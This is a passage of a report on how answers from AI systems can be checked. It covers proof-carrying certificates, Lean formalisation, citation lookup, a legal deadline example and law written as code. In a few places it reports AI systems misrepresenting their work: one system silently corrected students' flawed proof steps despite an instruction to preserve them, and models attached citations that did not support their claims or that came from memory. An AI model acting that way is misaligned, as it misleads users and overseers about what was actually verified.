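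If each of the five links held in 95% of cases (an invented figure), independently of the others, all five would hold in about 77%. Perfect checking of the inference would raise that to 81%. The gain is much larger where the inference is the link most likely to fail, as it is in a search through millions of combinations.

### Systems that say what they assume

The practice of attaching a proof to something untrusted, and being exact about what the proof covers, goes back to George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Necula wanted a computer, the host, to be able to run a stranger's program safely. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only the memory assigned to it. The stranger sends the program together with a proof. The host derives from the program's text the formula that must be true for the program to be safe, and checks that the proof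 establishes it. Because the host derives the formula itself, a proof about some other program is useless.

The proof shows only that this code obeys this policy. The host has to assume that the policy forbids everything harmful, that its own tools for deriving the formula and checking the proof are correct, and that the processor behaves as modelled. A safe program can also be useless, such as a mail filter that never touches forbidden memory but throws away every message. In *ProofSketcher*, Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) use the same division of labour for mathematical arguments, with a language model as the untrusted producer. They warn that the layer translating claims from one formal system into another is a common source of subtle errors.

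*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the idea to systems built around a language model. One certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. A model splits the answer into small claims, and the system scores how strongly each document supports or contradicts each claim. A formally checked program then adds up the scores and blocks the answer if too much of it is contradicted. In Koomullil's example, one claim in a medical answer with a support score of 95% is that the patient's kidney function is within the range for a drug. The drug's label, which the system had retrieved, contradicts that claim, but a score that counts only support misses the contradiction.

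The proof covers the sums and the blocking rule, but not whether the model split the answer properly or read the documents correctly. Koomullil explicitly assumes that the model does both, and also that paraphrases keep their meaning, that the confidence attached to each reasoning step is justified, and that repeated samples are independent. No mathematical proof can establish these assumptions, so anyone relying on the certificate should ask for test results on each. Koomullil doesn't try to prove that a diagnosis is correct, because that would require a formal description of the world.

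Koomullil's certificate for the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, shows how much this matters. Its proofs require no extra assumptions. In a test with deliberately unsafe file operations, the certificate blocked 67%, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. The certificate missed the remaining 33% because the conditions people had written didn't cover them.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a certificate that an agent's action obeys a policy, which the recipient can check without rerunning the agent's work. The policy first becomes a polynomial. Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the amount a equals the amount b on the purchase order, and the approver's number p is 1 or 2. An equation turns into a squared difference, "and" into addition and "or" into multiplication, which gives

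(a − b)² + (p − 1)² · (p − 2)².

The expression is zero exactly when the payment obeys the policy. With a and b both 500 and p = 2, it equals 0 + 1 · 0 = 0. If the agent tries to pay 510, it equals 100. A short cryptographic proof can convince the recipient that the agent has numbers that make the expression zero, even if those numbers stay private.

The proof shows only that suitable numbers exist, so an agent could invent a purchase order to match the invoice unless the policy ties b to something outside the agent's control, such as a record with the buyer's signature. Gabbay adds that the certificate doesn't show that the policy was a wise choice or that the program that turned it into a polynomial has no bugs. The scheme is still a proposal, and the practical version is under development.

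In all of these systems, an accepted proof stays accepted, but new information can overturn a conclusion about the world even if every step was in order. If one method scores 0.74 on a test and another 0.71, the comparison 0.74 > 0.71 will always be true, but it stops being a reason to prefer the first method once someone discovers that the two were tested under different conditions. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) therefore separates checking the support for a research claim from accepting the claim. In its language, LARA, authors declare claims, evidence and objections, and a checker labels each claim "justified", "defeated", "contested" or "gap" (no complete argument supports it). An objection can defeat a claim, and a good reply to the objection can restore it. The checker uses only what people have declared, so it doesn't establish that a measurement is accurate or that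 a formal claim matches the sentence beside it.

### Mathematics as the best case

A checked answer can be wrong in fewer ways in mathematics than in any other subject. A theorem doesn't depend on what a user remembered to mention or on laws that change every year. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step of the inference. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean the same thing as the theorem in the paper.

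In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, none with Lean code, over a sign error. But of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. One manuscript's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI published the code that went with each paper and never claimed that it always covered the main theorem. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

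So someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to read the formal statement. The post's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed. But the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This slip would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip in the other direction is more dangerous. If the formal version leaves out half of the conclusion or makes contradictory assumptions, it may be easy to prove, and the kernel will accept the proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found both kinds in collections of Lean problems used to test AI systems. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are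 equal, but the formal version dropped the second part. Across 13 versions of five collections, their programs found 398 defects with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or assumptions that nothing can satisfy.

Just reading the formal statement can be a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. A system built by the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's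 system proved it. This is decent evidence here because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false, but it would be poor evidence for an easy theorem.

### How often the translation goes wrong

Even experts often make these mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand, and reviewed each one in depth. They then used AI models to look for errors, found mistakes in 11 of the 50, and corrected them all before release. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, an older and widely used set of competition problems.

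Language models have made similar mistakes. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. Its example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A plausible translation omits the condition that the set isn't empty, but a function on an empty set has no maximum.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how far Lean's acceptance of a statement's form overstates its accuracy. They had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 textbook statements into Lean, and the agent could revise its work in response to error messages. Lean accepted the form of 87% of the results, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of the 227, or 24%, didn't state the original theorem. In one of these, every phrase of the original seems to have a counterpart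 in the formal version. The original theorem is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. But Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition of the formal version and doesn't contain the identity.

The error messages were partly responsible. They raised the share of statements that Lean accepted by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain were statements that failed the test of meaning. A model that keeps revising until the errors stop may produce a statement that is correct in form but no longer matches what the user wrote.

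Newer models do far better. When Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same statements, an AI judge rejected 54 of the translations, but a closer review attributed only 4 of those rejections to translation errors. The true number of errors may be higher, since nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations. The textbooks may also have been in both models' training data.

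Those statements were nearly all true, but a user's claim may be false. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 2% of the correct steps (18 of 1,038) and 19% of the incorrect ones (22 of 117). In 12 cases, Lean couldn't process a step with a small mistake, so the system corrected the mistake to continue, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. Faithful translation matters most when a user has misunderstood their own situation.

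A partial remedy is to accept inexact translations. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) look for two formal versions of a statement instead of one: a stricter version that implies the original, and a looser version that the original implies. In the benefit example, a student who met the stricter version could safely be told "yes", and one who failed the looser version could safely be told "no". Anyone who met only the looser version would need a caseworker. The method still relies on a language model to judge whether each version is in fact stricter or looser than the ordinary words.

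All these error rates come from mathematics, where words have unusually exact meanings. Even there, Browning and colleagues found that authors leave out conventions that experts take for granted and don't always make clear which of several definitions they mean. People leave much more unsaid in ordinary requests, and vague legal terms may have no exact formal equivalent.

### Four grades of request

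How much of a request a witness can settle depends on whether people can agree beforehand on what a correct answer would be. That suggests a test, which takes the stated facts as given and assigns each request to the first grade it meets:

1. The request has a **full witness** if competent people would agree on what makes the whole answer correct, and evidence delivered with the answer could confirm it in, say, a tenth of the time that answering takes.
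2. It has a **partial witness** if this is true only of some claims in the answer, and those claims matter to the person asking.
3. It has a **delayed witness** if no such claims exist but a later event or test will show whether the answer was right.
4. Otherwise it has **no witness**.

"Fit these forty parcels into three vans without overloading any of them" clearly has a full witness. Finding an arrangement may take many attempts, but checking one only requires confirming that each parcel appears once and adding up three columns of weights. The benefit question is a borderline case. If every condition is a number or a date, and the agency has published a complete formal version of the rules, the list of conditions settles the question. But SNAP treats people who usually buy food and cook together as one household, so if the student sometimes shares meals with a flatmate, someone has to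 judge whether that counts. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) similarly found that having a language model extract the facts and a logic program apply the rules worked much better than the model alone for objective policies, but helped little with subjective ones because the model extracted the facts wrongly.

A request to choose between two used cars clearly has a partial witness. Documents can confirm the prices, the mileage and any safety recalls, but the buyer still has to decide how much a bigger boot is worth. "Improve my cover letter" is borderline. A program can confirm that the new version is under 300 words and that no employer's name has changed, but those are rarely the reasons someone asks for help with a cover letter. If a checker can test only those claims, the request belongs with those that have no witness.

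"Will my parcel arrive by Friday?" has a delayed witness, because the person will know by Friday evening. "How likely is it to rain on Saturday?" has a less clear one, because neither rain nor sunshine on Saturday would show that an answer of 30% was wrong. The outcomes of a few hundred 30% forecasts would show whether it rains about 30% of the time, so they test the forecaster's record more than any one answer.

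No evidence could settle "Was I right to end the friendship?", now or later, because people who know all the facts can still disagree about what would make an answer correct. "Should I take the job in Leeds?" comes closer to having a delayed witness. Two years later, someone who took the job will know how it turned out, but not how things would have gone if they had stayed where they were.

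## Sources, quotations and figures as witnesses

In professional work, the most common witness is a citation. A legal brief cites a judgment, and a medical answer links to a guideline, so a reader who doubts the claim can check the source. But relying on a citation means assuming four different things, and some take far more work to check than others.

| Check | What it takes | An error it catches |
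|---|---|---|
| 1. The source exists | Looking up the citation | A judgment that no court ever gave |
| 2. It contains the quoted words or figure | Searching its text | An invented quotation from a real judgment |
| 3. It supports the claim | Reading the passage and judging | Advice for diabetic patients, cited for all patients |
| 4. No other source overrides it | Searching everything that might | A judgment that a higher court has since reversed |

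A program can do the first two checks by exact lookup. The third needs a person or system that understands both the claim and the passage. The fourth is a claim of absence, so no single document can prove it. In law the last two overlap, because a judgment supports a claim only in the right setting. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists jurisdiction, date, type of court and stage of the proceedings among the things that must match.

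A Delaware lawsuit, Leiske v. Kidd, shows that a brief can pass the second check and fail the third. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts that the defendants accused the plaintiffs of inventing quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A search for invented quotations would have found none in the corrected brief, because it no longer presented those words as quotations.

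### Looking up citations and quotations

An American case citation locates a case by volume, series of law reports and page. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that location is Malcolm v. National Gypsum, so the lookup has to compare the name as well as the number. Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, offers developers a tool that matches citations against more than 18 million in its CourtListener database, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

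Finding a cited case in a database is good evidence that it exists, but failing to find it proves little unless the database is complete. Free American databases are incomplete. In Liu and colleagues' test, CourtListener returned nothing for 132 genuine citations. Of these, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as false, while GPT-5, which searched other sources more often, flagged 25%. Canada has a single free database with nearly all judgments since 2001, so a failed search there is much stronger evidence that a case doesn't exist.

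Checking a quotation means comparing text, with some allowance for differences in capitals, formatting and ellipses. This needs some care, because an ellipsis can leave out a "not". Page references are harder to check than they seem. Of the judgments that AI agents retrieved for Liu and colleagues, 20% had no usable text or no page numbers, because official page numbers often appear only in commercial databases.

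### Invented citations in court

Many people who file court documents skip even the first check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court documents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. According to its page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database includes a case, with a few exceptions, only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Most cases involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

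Charlotin's quarterly case count has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools. In June, Liu and colleagues expected no such improvement. They gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Their experiment ended with models from late 2025, so it doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation.

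Charlotin thinks the total is small, all things considered. That may be right for invented cases, which a court can detect with one search. The count is less informative about real cases cited for points they don't establish, because someone has to read the judgment to notice the error.

### Binding a figure to its record

Figures suit exact checking especially well. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a protocol for answers that draw on a database. It is meant for cases where a language model retrieves the right figure but writes a different one. Solatorio demonstrates it with a question about the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024.

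1. The database returns a record with the indicator (annual GDP growth), the country, the year, the value 5.69201612823412 and an identifier, 0328.
2. The model writes its answer and puts the figure in a tag that carries the identifier. In the demonstration it wrote 5.69 and tagged it 0328.
3. Before the answer appears on the screen, a separate program finds record 0328 and compares its value with the tagged figure.
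4. The program labels the figure "Verified" if the two match and "Flagged" if they don't. A figure without a tag is "Bare" and gets no mark.

A policy fixed beforehand defines what counts as a match. The demonstration used the strictest one, exact equality, so the rounded 5.69 triggered a warning. Other policies permit rounding, abbreviations such as "K" for thousand, or a small deviation if the text includes a word like "about". Solatorio suggests that the data's publisher could set the policy, with exact equality for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth.

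A loose policy can accept wrong figures. Solatorio's rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the true value is 5.7 and the policy is to round to whole numbers, the program accepts 6, as intended, but it also accepts 6.4, which rounds to 6 too.

The protocol is sound in the narrow sense that a figure gets the label "Verified" only if it matches the record named in its tag under the policy. It is also complete for figures that the model tags properly, since every match gets the label. All other figures stay unverified, including those with a missing tag or an unknown identifier. The model can't produce the label by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the display program assigns the label independently. Checking each figure takes one lookup and one comparison, which is negligible compared with generating the answer.

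The program never examines the sentence around the figure. If the model had written that unemployment in the Philippines was 5.69%, with the same tag, the program would still have marked the figure "Verified" under a policy of rounding to two decimals. The model made a milder error in the demonstration when it described the growth rate as "projected", although nothing in the record marks it as a projection. Showing the record's indicator, country and year beside the figure would help a reader catch the unemployment error, and Solatorio's design makes such details available when the user hovers over the mark. These details would not help with a true sentence that answers the wrong question. Someone who wants to know whether the average Filipino became richer needs growth per person, which a verified figure for total growth doesn't provide.

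The protocol also doesn't yet cover figures that the model calculates from others, such as ratios, and it can't detect an error in the database. If the model omits the tags, most figures stay "Bare". Solatorio says models tagged reasonably well in early experiments but gives no rates. He also worries that people will take the mark as approval of the whole answer.

### How often the source supports the claim

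The third check has two much-cited baselines, one from law and one from medicine. For law, Magesh and colleagues ran a preregistered evaluation of commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) names Casetext, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis among the vendors. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), even though some vendors had advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. The failures included incorrect answers and answers that rested on the wrong sources.

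Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, which uses a language model to check whether the web pages cited in a medical answer support its statements. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported, and about 30% of individual statements were unsupported even for GPT-4o with web search. The percentages for responses and statements are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely because a single unsupported statement means the response is not fully supported. If an answer makes ten statements, each with an independent 93% chance of being supported, the whole answer is fully supported only about half the time.

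Newer measurements show the same gap between citing a source and being supported by it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web search, using questions from a pool of 130, and checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the share of claims that the page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Support fell with more searching, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, though the links still worked. The low figures may be partly due to the method, which applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Newer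 models have replaced most of those tested.

The most realistic of the medical measurements concerns the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and used a small model trained to compare the overviews' statements with the pages they cited. After correcting for the model's errors, they found that the cited pages supported about 57% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims without a citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews for high-risk questions lacked sources more often (18%) than those for low-risk questions (6%).

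Requiring an exact quotation for every claim should make the third check easier, since the reader no longer has to search a whole page. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Verifiable by Construction* with 14 models and 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, all written to be answerable from four clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78%.

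Most of these failures were incomplete witnesses, and contradictions were very rare. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation covered only the aspirin, not the 12 weeks. A second model searched the guideline sections that Claude had read and found the missing evidence for many such claims, which raised the share of supported claims from 37% to 85%. Most models also improved when told explicitly to quote support for every point. A smaller group of errors is more worrying because the claims went beyond the guideline itself, for instance by turning "should" into "must" or extending advice to more patients.

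A citation may also have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) sorts the claims made by small open models by whether they came from the supplied passages or from memory. The four larger models in the test attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. The experiment was designed so that the passages could not support the claims from memory.

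None of this measures whether the claims are true. Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against physician-written criteria and found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. A statement can be correct even if the cited source doesn't support it, and the source itself can contain an error or an outdated recommendation. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) similarly found no reliable link between how often six chatbots cited sources and how often they were right, though six is a small number for a correlation. Passing the third check leaves open whether the source is right, so its value as evidence depends on the source and on the fourth check.

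### Automatic judges of support

The errors of automatic judges matter because nearly all the figures above come from such judges, and because one could do the third check for the user. The classifier in the Google study agreed with human readers on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support that the classifier had missed. Because the classifier was too strict, the corrected rate of support is higher than the raw one.

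Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave their judge only the question, one claim and its quotations to read, which is an easier task. On a sample of 70 cases, the judge agreed with two human annotators, both among the paper's authors, almost as well as they agreed with each other. Short quotations seem to help a model, as they help a person, by leaving less to read. Two other models agreed with this judge somewhat less, so the exact percentages depend on the choice of judge.

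Finding bad citations in legal documents is harder, because the checker must also obtain the sources. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from real appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, including some false case summaries written by models. An agent built on GPT-5, with access to legal databases, found 84% of the errors. It reliably spotted invented cases and mismatched names, and found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented cases, but only 53% of the wrong page references. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, found fewer of the errors (63%), but 76% of the passages it flagged contained one.

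Those alarm rates make the systems look better than they should, because about a quarter of the citations in the full dataset were faulty. If Claude's error rates carried over to documents in which only 2% of citations were faulty, then by a rough calculation five out of six alarms would be false. A lawyer checking a brief before filing it might still accept that, because following up a false alarm only takes time, but an alarm would be a poor basis for accusing an opponent of faulty citations.

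The researchers found that many of the GPT-5 agent's misses on invented cases, mismatched names and altered quotations had little to do with legal judgement. In 37% of the misses, the agent had used up its 30 permitted steps, sometimes by repeating searches that had already failed. In another 31%, it made procedural mistakes, such as stopping before it had looked at every citation. An ordinary program that goes through the citations one by one wouldn't make these mistakes, so it makes sense to give it the first two checks and keep the model for the third.

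### Whether anyone opens the source

A witness protects users only if somebody checks it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured how often people check. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The answer was wrong half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

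Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked. Participants were less likely to check if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

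Links in the chatbot's answers made up about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. Even the people who checked diligently nearly always ran their own search instead of using the links as witnesses. Participants could not have spotted a wrong answer by finding a broken link, because the researchers had selected answers, both right and wrong, in which every link worked.

Opening ordinary web pages didn't make participants more accurate either. One reason is that the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first. A participant trying to confirm "Asian elephants" could therefore find a page that supported it. That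 claim passes the third check but fails the fourth. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools did score higher, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The participants had agreed to install tracking software and were paid a small amount to answer, so they may have checked more than people do at home. The experiment also used trivia questions, and someone facing a lawsuit or worried about a lump might be more careful.

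Still, better links would change nothing for people like the 63, and could even do harm if they make a wrong answer look more credible. The checks that a program can do should therefore run before the answer appears, as in Solatorio's protocol, so that they don't depend on how much the user trusts chatbots. For the third check, the answer could display the supporting sentence next to the claim, so that the user only has to read a line or two instead of opening and searching a page. The experiment didn't test whether people would read that line.

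A witness that the user doesn't check can still be useful if someone else has a reason to check it. In Leiske v. Kidd, the opposing side found the invented quotations. The parent who asked Google about a child's head had no opponent to read the cited pages and point out that none recommended keeping the child awake.

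## Legal requests

Legislatures and courts write their rules down, so a legal answer can usually cite the text it relies on. How much the citation proves depends on the request. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) sorts chatbot conversations into five main types of legal request, and the table gives each type a grade. The examples come from the paper, and the times are rough guesses for a simple matter.

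| Request | Best available witness | Who could check it, and at what cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and deadlines ("How do I file an appeal?") | The rule, the starting date and the count of days | Anyone with a calendar, two minutes; a lawyer with the court's file, perhaps fifteen | Full if the request states every relevant fact, otherwise partial |
| Explanation ("What is the difference between civil and criminal law?") | The passages it relies on, with their dates | A careful reader, a few minutes per claim | Partial |
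| Review of a document ("What does this clause mean?") | The clause and the definitions it uses | The user, minutes; a lawyer for the legal effect, an hour | Partial |
| Drafting ("Draft a termination clause") | Results of checks on terms, cross-references and required clauses | A program, seconds; a lawyer and the client for the rest, an hour or more | Partial |
| Rights and options ("Can my landlord evict me for this?") | The conditions in the rule, each matched to a fact | A lawyer, an hour or more | Partial where the rule is precise; delayed or none where everything depends on a word like "reasonable" |

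### Working out a deadline

Suppose a US federal court enters a civil judgment on Friday 6 March 2026, and the loser asks for the last day to appeal. The rules are national, and the Fourth Circuit is one of the appeals courts that publish them. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) allows 30 days from entry of the judgment, and the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 26. Computing and Extending Time* (2026) sets out how to count them:

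1. Leave out the day of the event, so 7 March is day 1.
2. Count every day, including weekends and holidays. Day 25 is 31 March and day 30 is 5 April.
3. If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or legal holiday, continue to the next day that is none of these. 5 April is a Sunday, so the period ends on Monday 6 April.

These steps are a full witness for the arithmetic, and anyone with a calendar can check them. A holiday could still change the deadline, because 6 April 2026 is Easter Monday. That isn't a federal holiday, but Rule 26 also counts holidays declared by the state where the trial court or the appeals clerk's office is located. The Government of the U.S. Virgin Islands' *Governor Albert Bryan Jr. Announces Government Office Closures for Easter Holiday* (2026) lists that Monday as an official holiday. If "state" in the rule includes territories, someone appealing from the federal court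 there has until Tuesday.

Other facts can change the date by much more. If the United States or one of its agencies is a party, the limit is 60 days, which gives 5 May. If anyone files certain motions in time, such as one asking the judge to alter the judgment, the period restarts for everyone when the court disposes of the last of them. Some judgments require a separate document. According to the Fourth Circuit, if the court never issues one, the judgment counts as entered only after it has been in the court's register for 150 days, which would move the deadline to early September.

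A lawyer can find most of these facts in the court's file. But usually only a final decision can be appealed, and lawyers sometimes disagree about whether an order ended the case. The person asking may not know that these details matter, and so may leave them out. A request gets a full witness if it states all the facts, so "I lost my case on 6 March" gets only a partial one.

Even a filing deadline set by a judge can be wrong. In Bowles v. Russell (U.S. Supreme Court, 2007), a trial judge had reopened the time for Keith Bowles to appeal. The rule allowed 14 days from the order of 10 February 2004, but the judge gave him 17. Comparing the order with the rule would have exposed the mistake in a minute. Bowles filed on 26 February, a day before the judge's deadline but two days after the legal one, and the Court held that the appeals court had no power to hear his appeal. Dorf (2007), in *The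 Supreme Court's Most Kafkaesque Decision*, points out that Bowles lost his one chance to have a federal appeals court review alleged errors in his murder conviction.

### Whether a case is still good law

Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s supported Bowles, because they excused people who had relied on a judge's mistake about timing. In 2007 the Court overruled both to the extent that they allowed exceptions to jurisdictional deadlines, which courts have no power to waive.

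Lawyers look for such changes with citators, services that list the later decisions citing a case and flag any that overrule, reverse or criticise it. The best known are the commercial services Shepard's and KeyCite. If a citator shows that a court has overruled a case, the later judgment is a witness that the user can read. A clean record is weaker evidence, because editors may have missed or mislabelled a relevant decision, and a court can undermine a case without naming it. The law librarian Paul Hellyer compared three citators in 2018 and found that they often differed on whether a later case had treated an earlier one negatively.

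A flag doesn't show which part of a decision has changed, either. In *Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services of Chicago* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Bowles* and explained that a deadline is jurisdictional if a statute sets it, but not if it appears only in a court-made rule. Someone who finds *Hamer* through a citator still has to work out whether a statute sets their own deadline. A statute sets the 30-day deadline in the example, so filing after 6 April would normally end the appeal unless the trial court granted an extension.

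Explanations of statutes go out of date in the same way. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites a test on French tax law in which a standard retrieval system never found the version in force on the relevant date. In another test, on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, nine language models strongly favoured the newer law even where the old law applied. An explanation should therefore give the date of each passage it relies on. A reader can then compare each claim with its source, but may need a lawyer to notice an exception the explanation left out.

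### Checking a document

A contract review is easier to check than most legal research, because the user already has the main source. If an answer quotes the clause on early repayment, the user can find it in a minute. A claim that there is no charge for early repayment takes much longer to confirm, as most claims of absence do, because someone has to read the whole contract. Even a clause that the user has found might be unenforceable under a consumer protection law.

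A program can check more in drafting. It can check whether a contract defines every capitalised term exactly once, whether every cross-referenced clause exists, and whether any clause on a list of required clauses is missing. In a lease, for example, it could report that clause 9 mentions a "Security Deposit" although the definitions list only a "Deposit", and that clause 12 refers to a clause 14(c) that doesn't exist.

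Contradictions take more work to find. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) mentions earlier research that translated contract clauses into logic and used a solver to search for inconsistencies. Suppose clause 4 of a lease allows a tenant to leave on one month's notice, clause 11 forbids leaving in the first year, and no clause specifies which prevails. The case of a tenant who gives notice in month five is a witness to the conflict, and anyone can confirm it by reading the two clauses. A report of "no conflicts" is less reliable because it depends on a faithful translation of the whole lease.

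None of these checks shows that the lease suits the client. A shopkeeper who wants to be able to leave if trade is poor needs a clause that allows it, but a lease without one can still be consistent. The program would detect the omission only if someone had put that clause on the list, which means asking the shopkeeper what could go wrong. A lawyer would also have to judge whether the wording would hold up in a dispute.

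### Law written as code

Advice on rights and options applies rules to someone's circumstances, as in the benefit example. Catala is a programming language for rules that consist mainly of dates and amounts. According to *Catala* (2021), each paragraph of a statute gets its own piece of code, so a lawyer can compare the two side by side. Statutes tend to state a general rule and add exceptions, sometimes many pages later. Catala lets a programmer add an exception that overrides the general rule without rewriting that rule.

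*Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) demonstrates this with section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell a home can exclude up to 250,000 dollars of the gain from their income if they owned it and used it as their main residence for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph raises the limit to 500,000 dollars for certain couples. Suppose a single person sells after living there for three years and gains 300,000 dollars. The witness has two steps: three years is at least two, and 300,000 is more than 250,000, so the seller excludes 250,000. Encoding the rule still requires choosing how to count two years. The Catala version uses 730 days, but two years that include a 29 February have 731. Section 121 doesn't settle which count to use, but a Treasury regulation accepts 730.

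French agencies have long used programs to calculate taxes and benefits. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko) explains that the income tax program uses a language from 1990. Merigoux's team chose housing benefits for Catala's largest trial. These benefits pay about 18 billion euros a year to more than 5.5 million recipients, according to *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022). The team turned 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours.

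They found mistakes in the law itself. An executive order gave an amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47 and omitted a table of figures, and the government corrected both in July 2022.

*Rules, Computation and Politics* examines the choices that programmers make without anyone noticing. Its researchers had no access to the government's program for housing benefits, so they wrote their own and interviewed the officials who draft the rules. They sort the choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". They found that nobody in the administration had an overview of this area of law, and that mistakes in published texts were normal.

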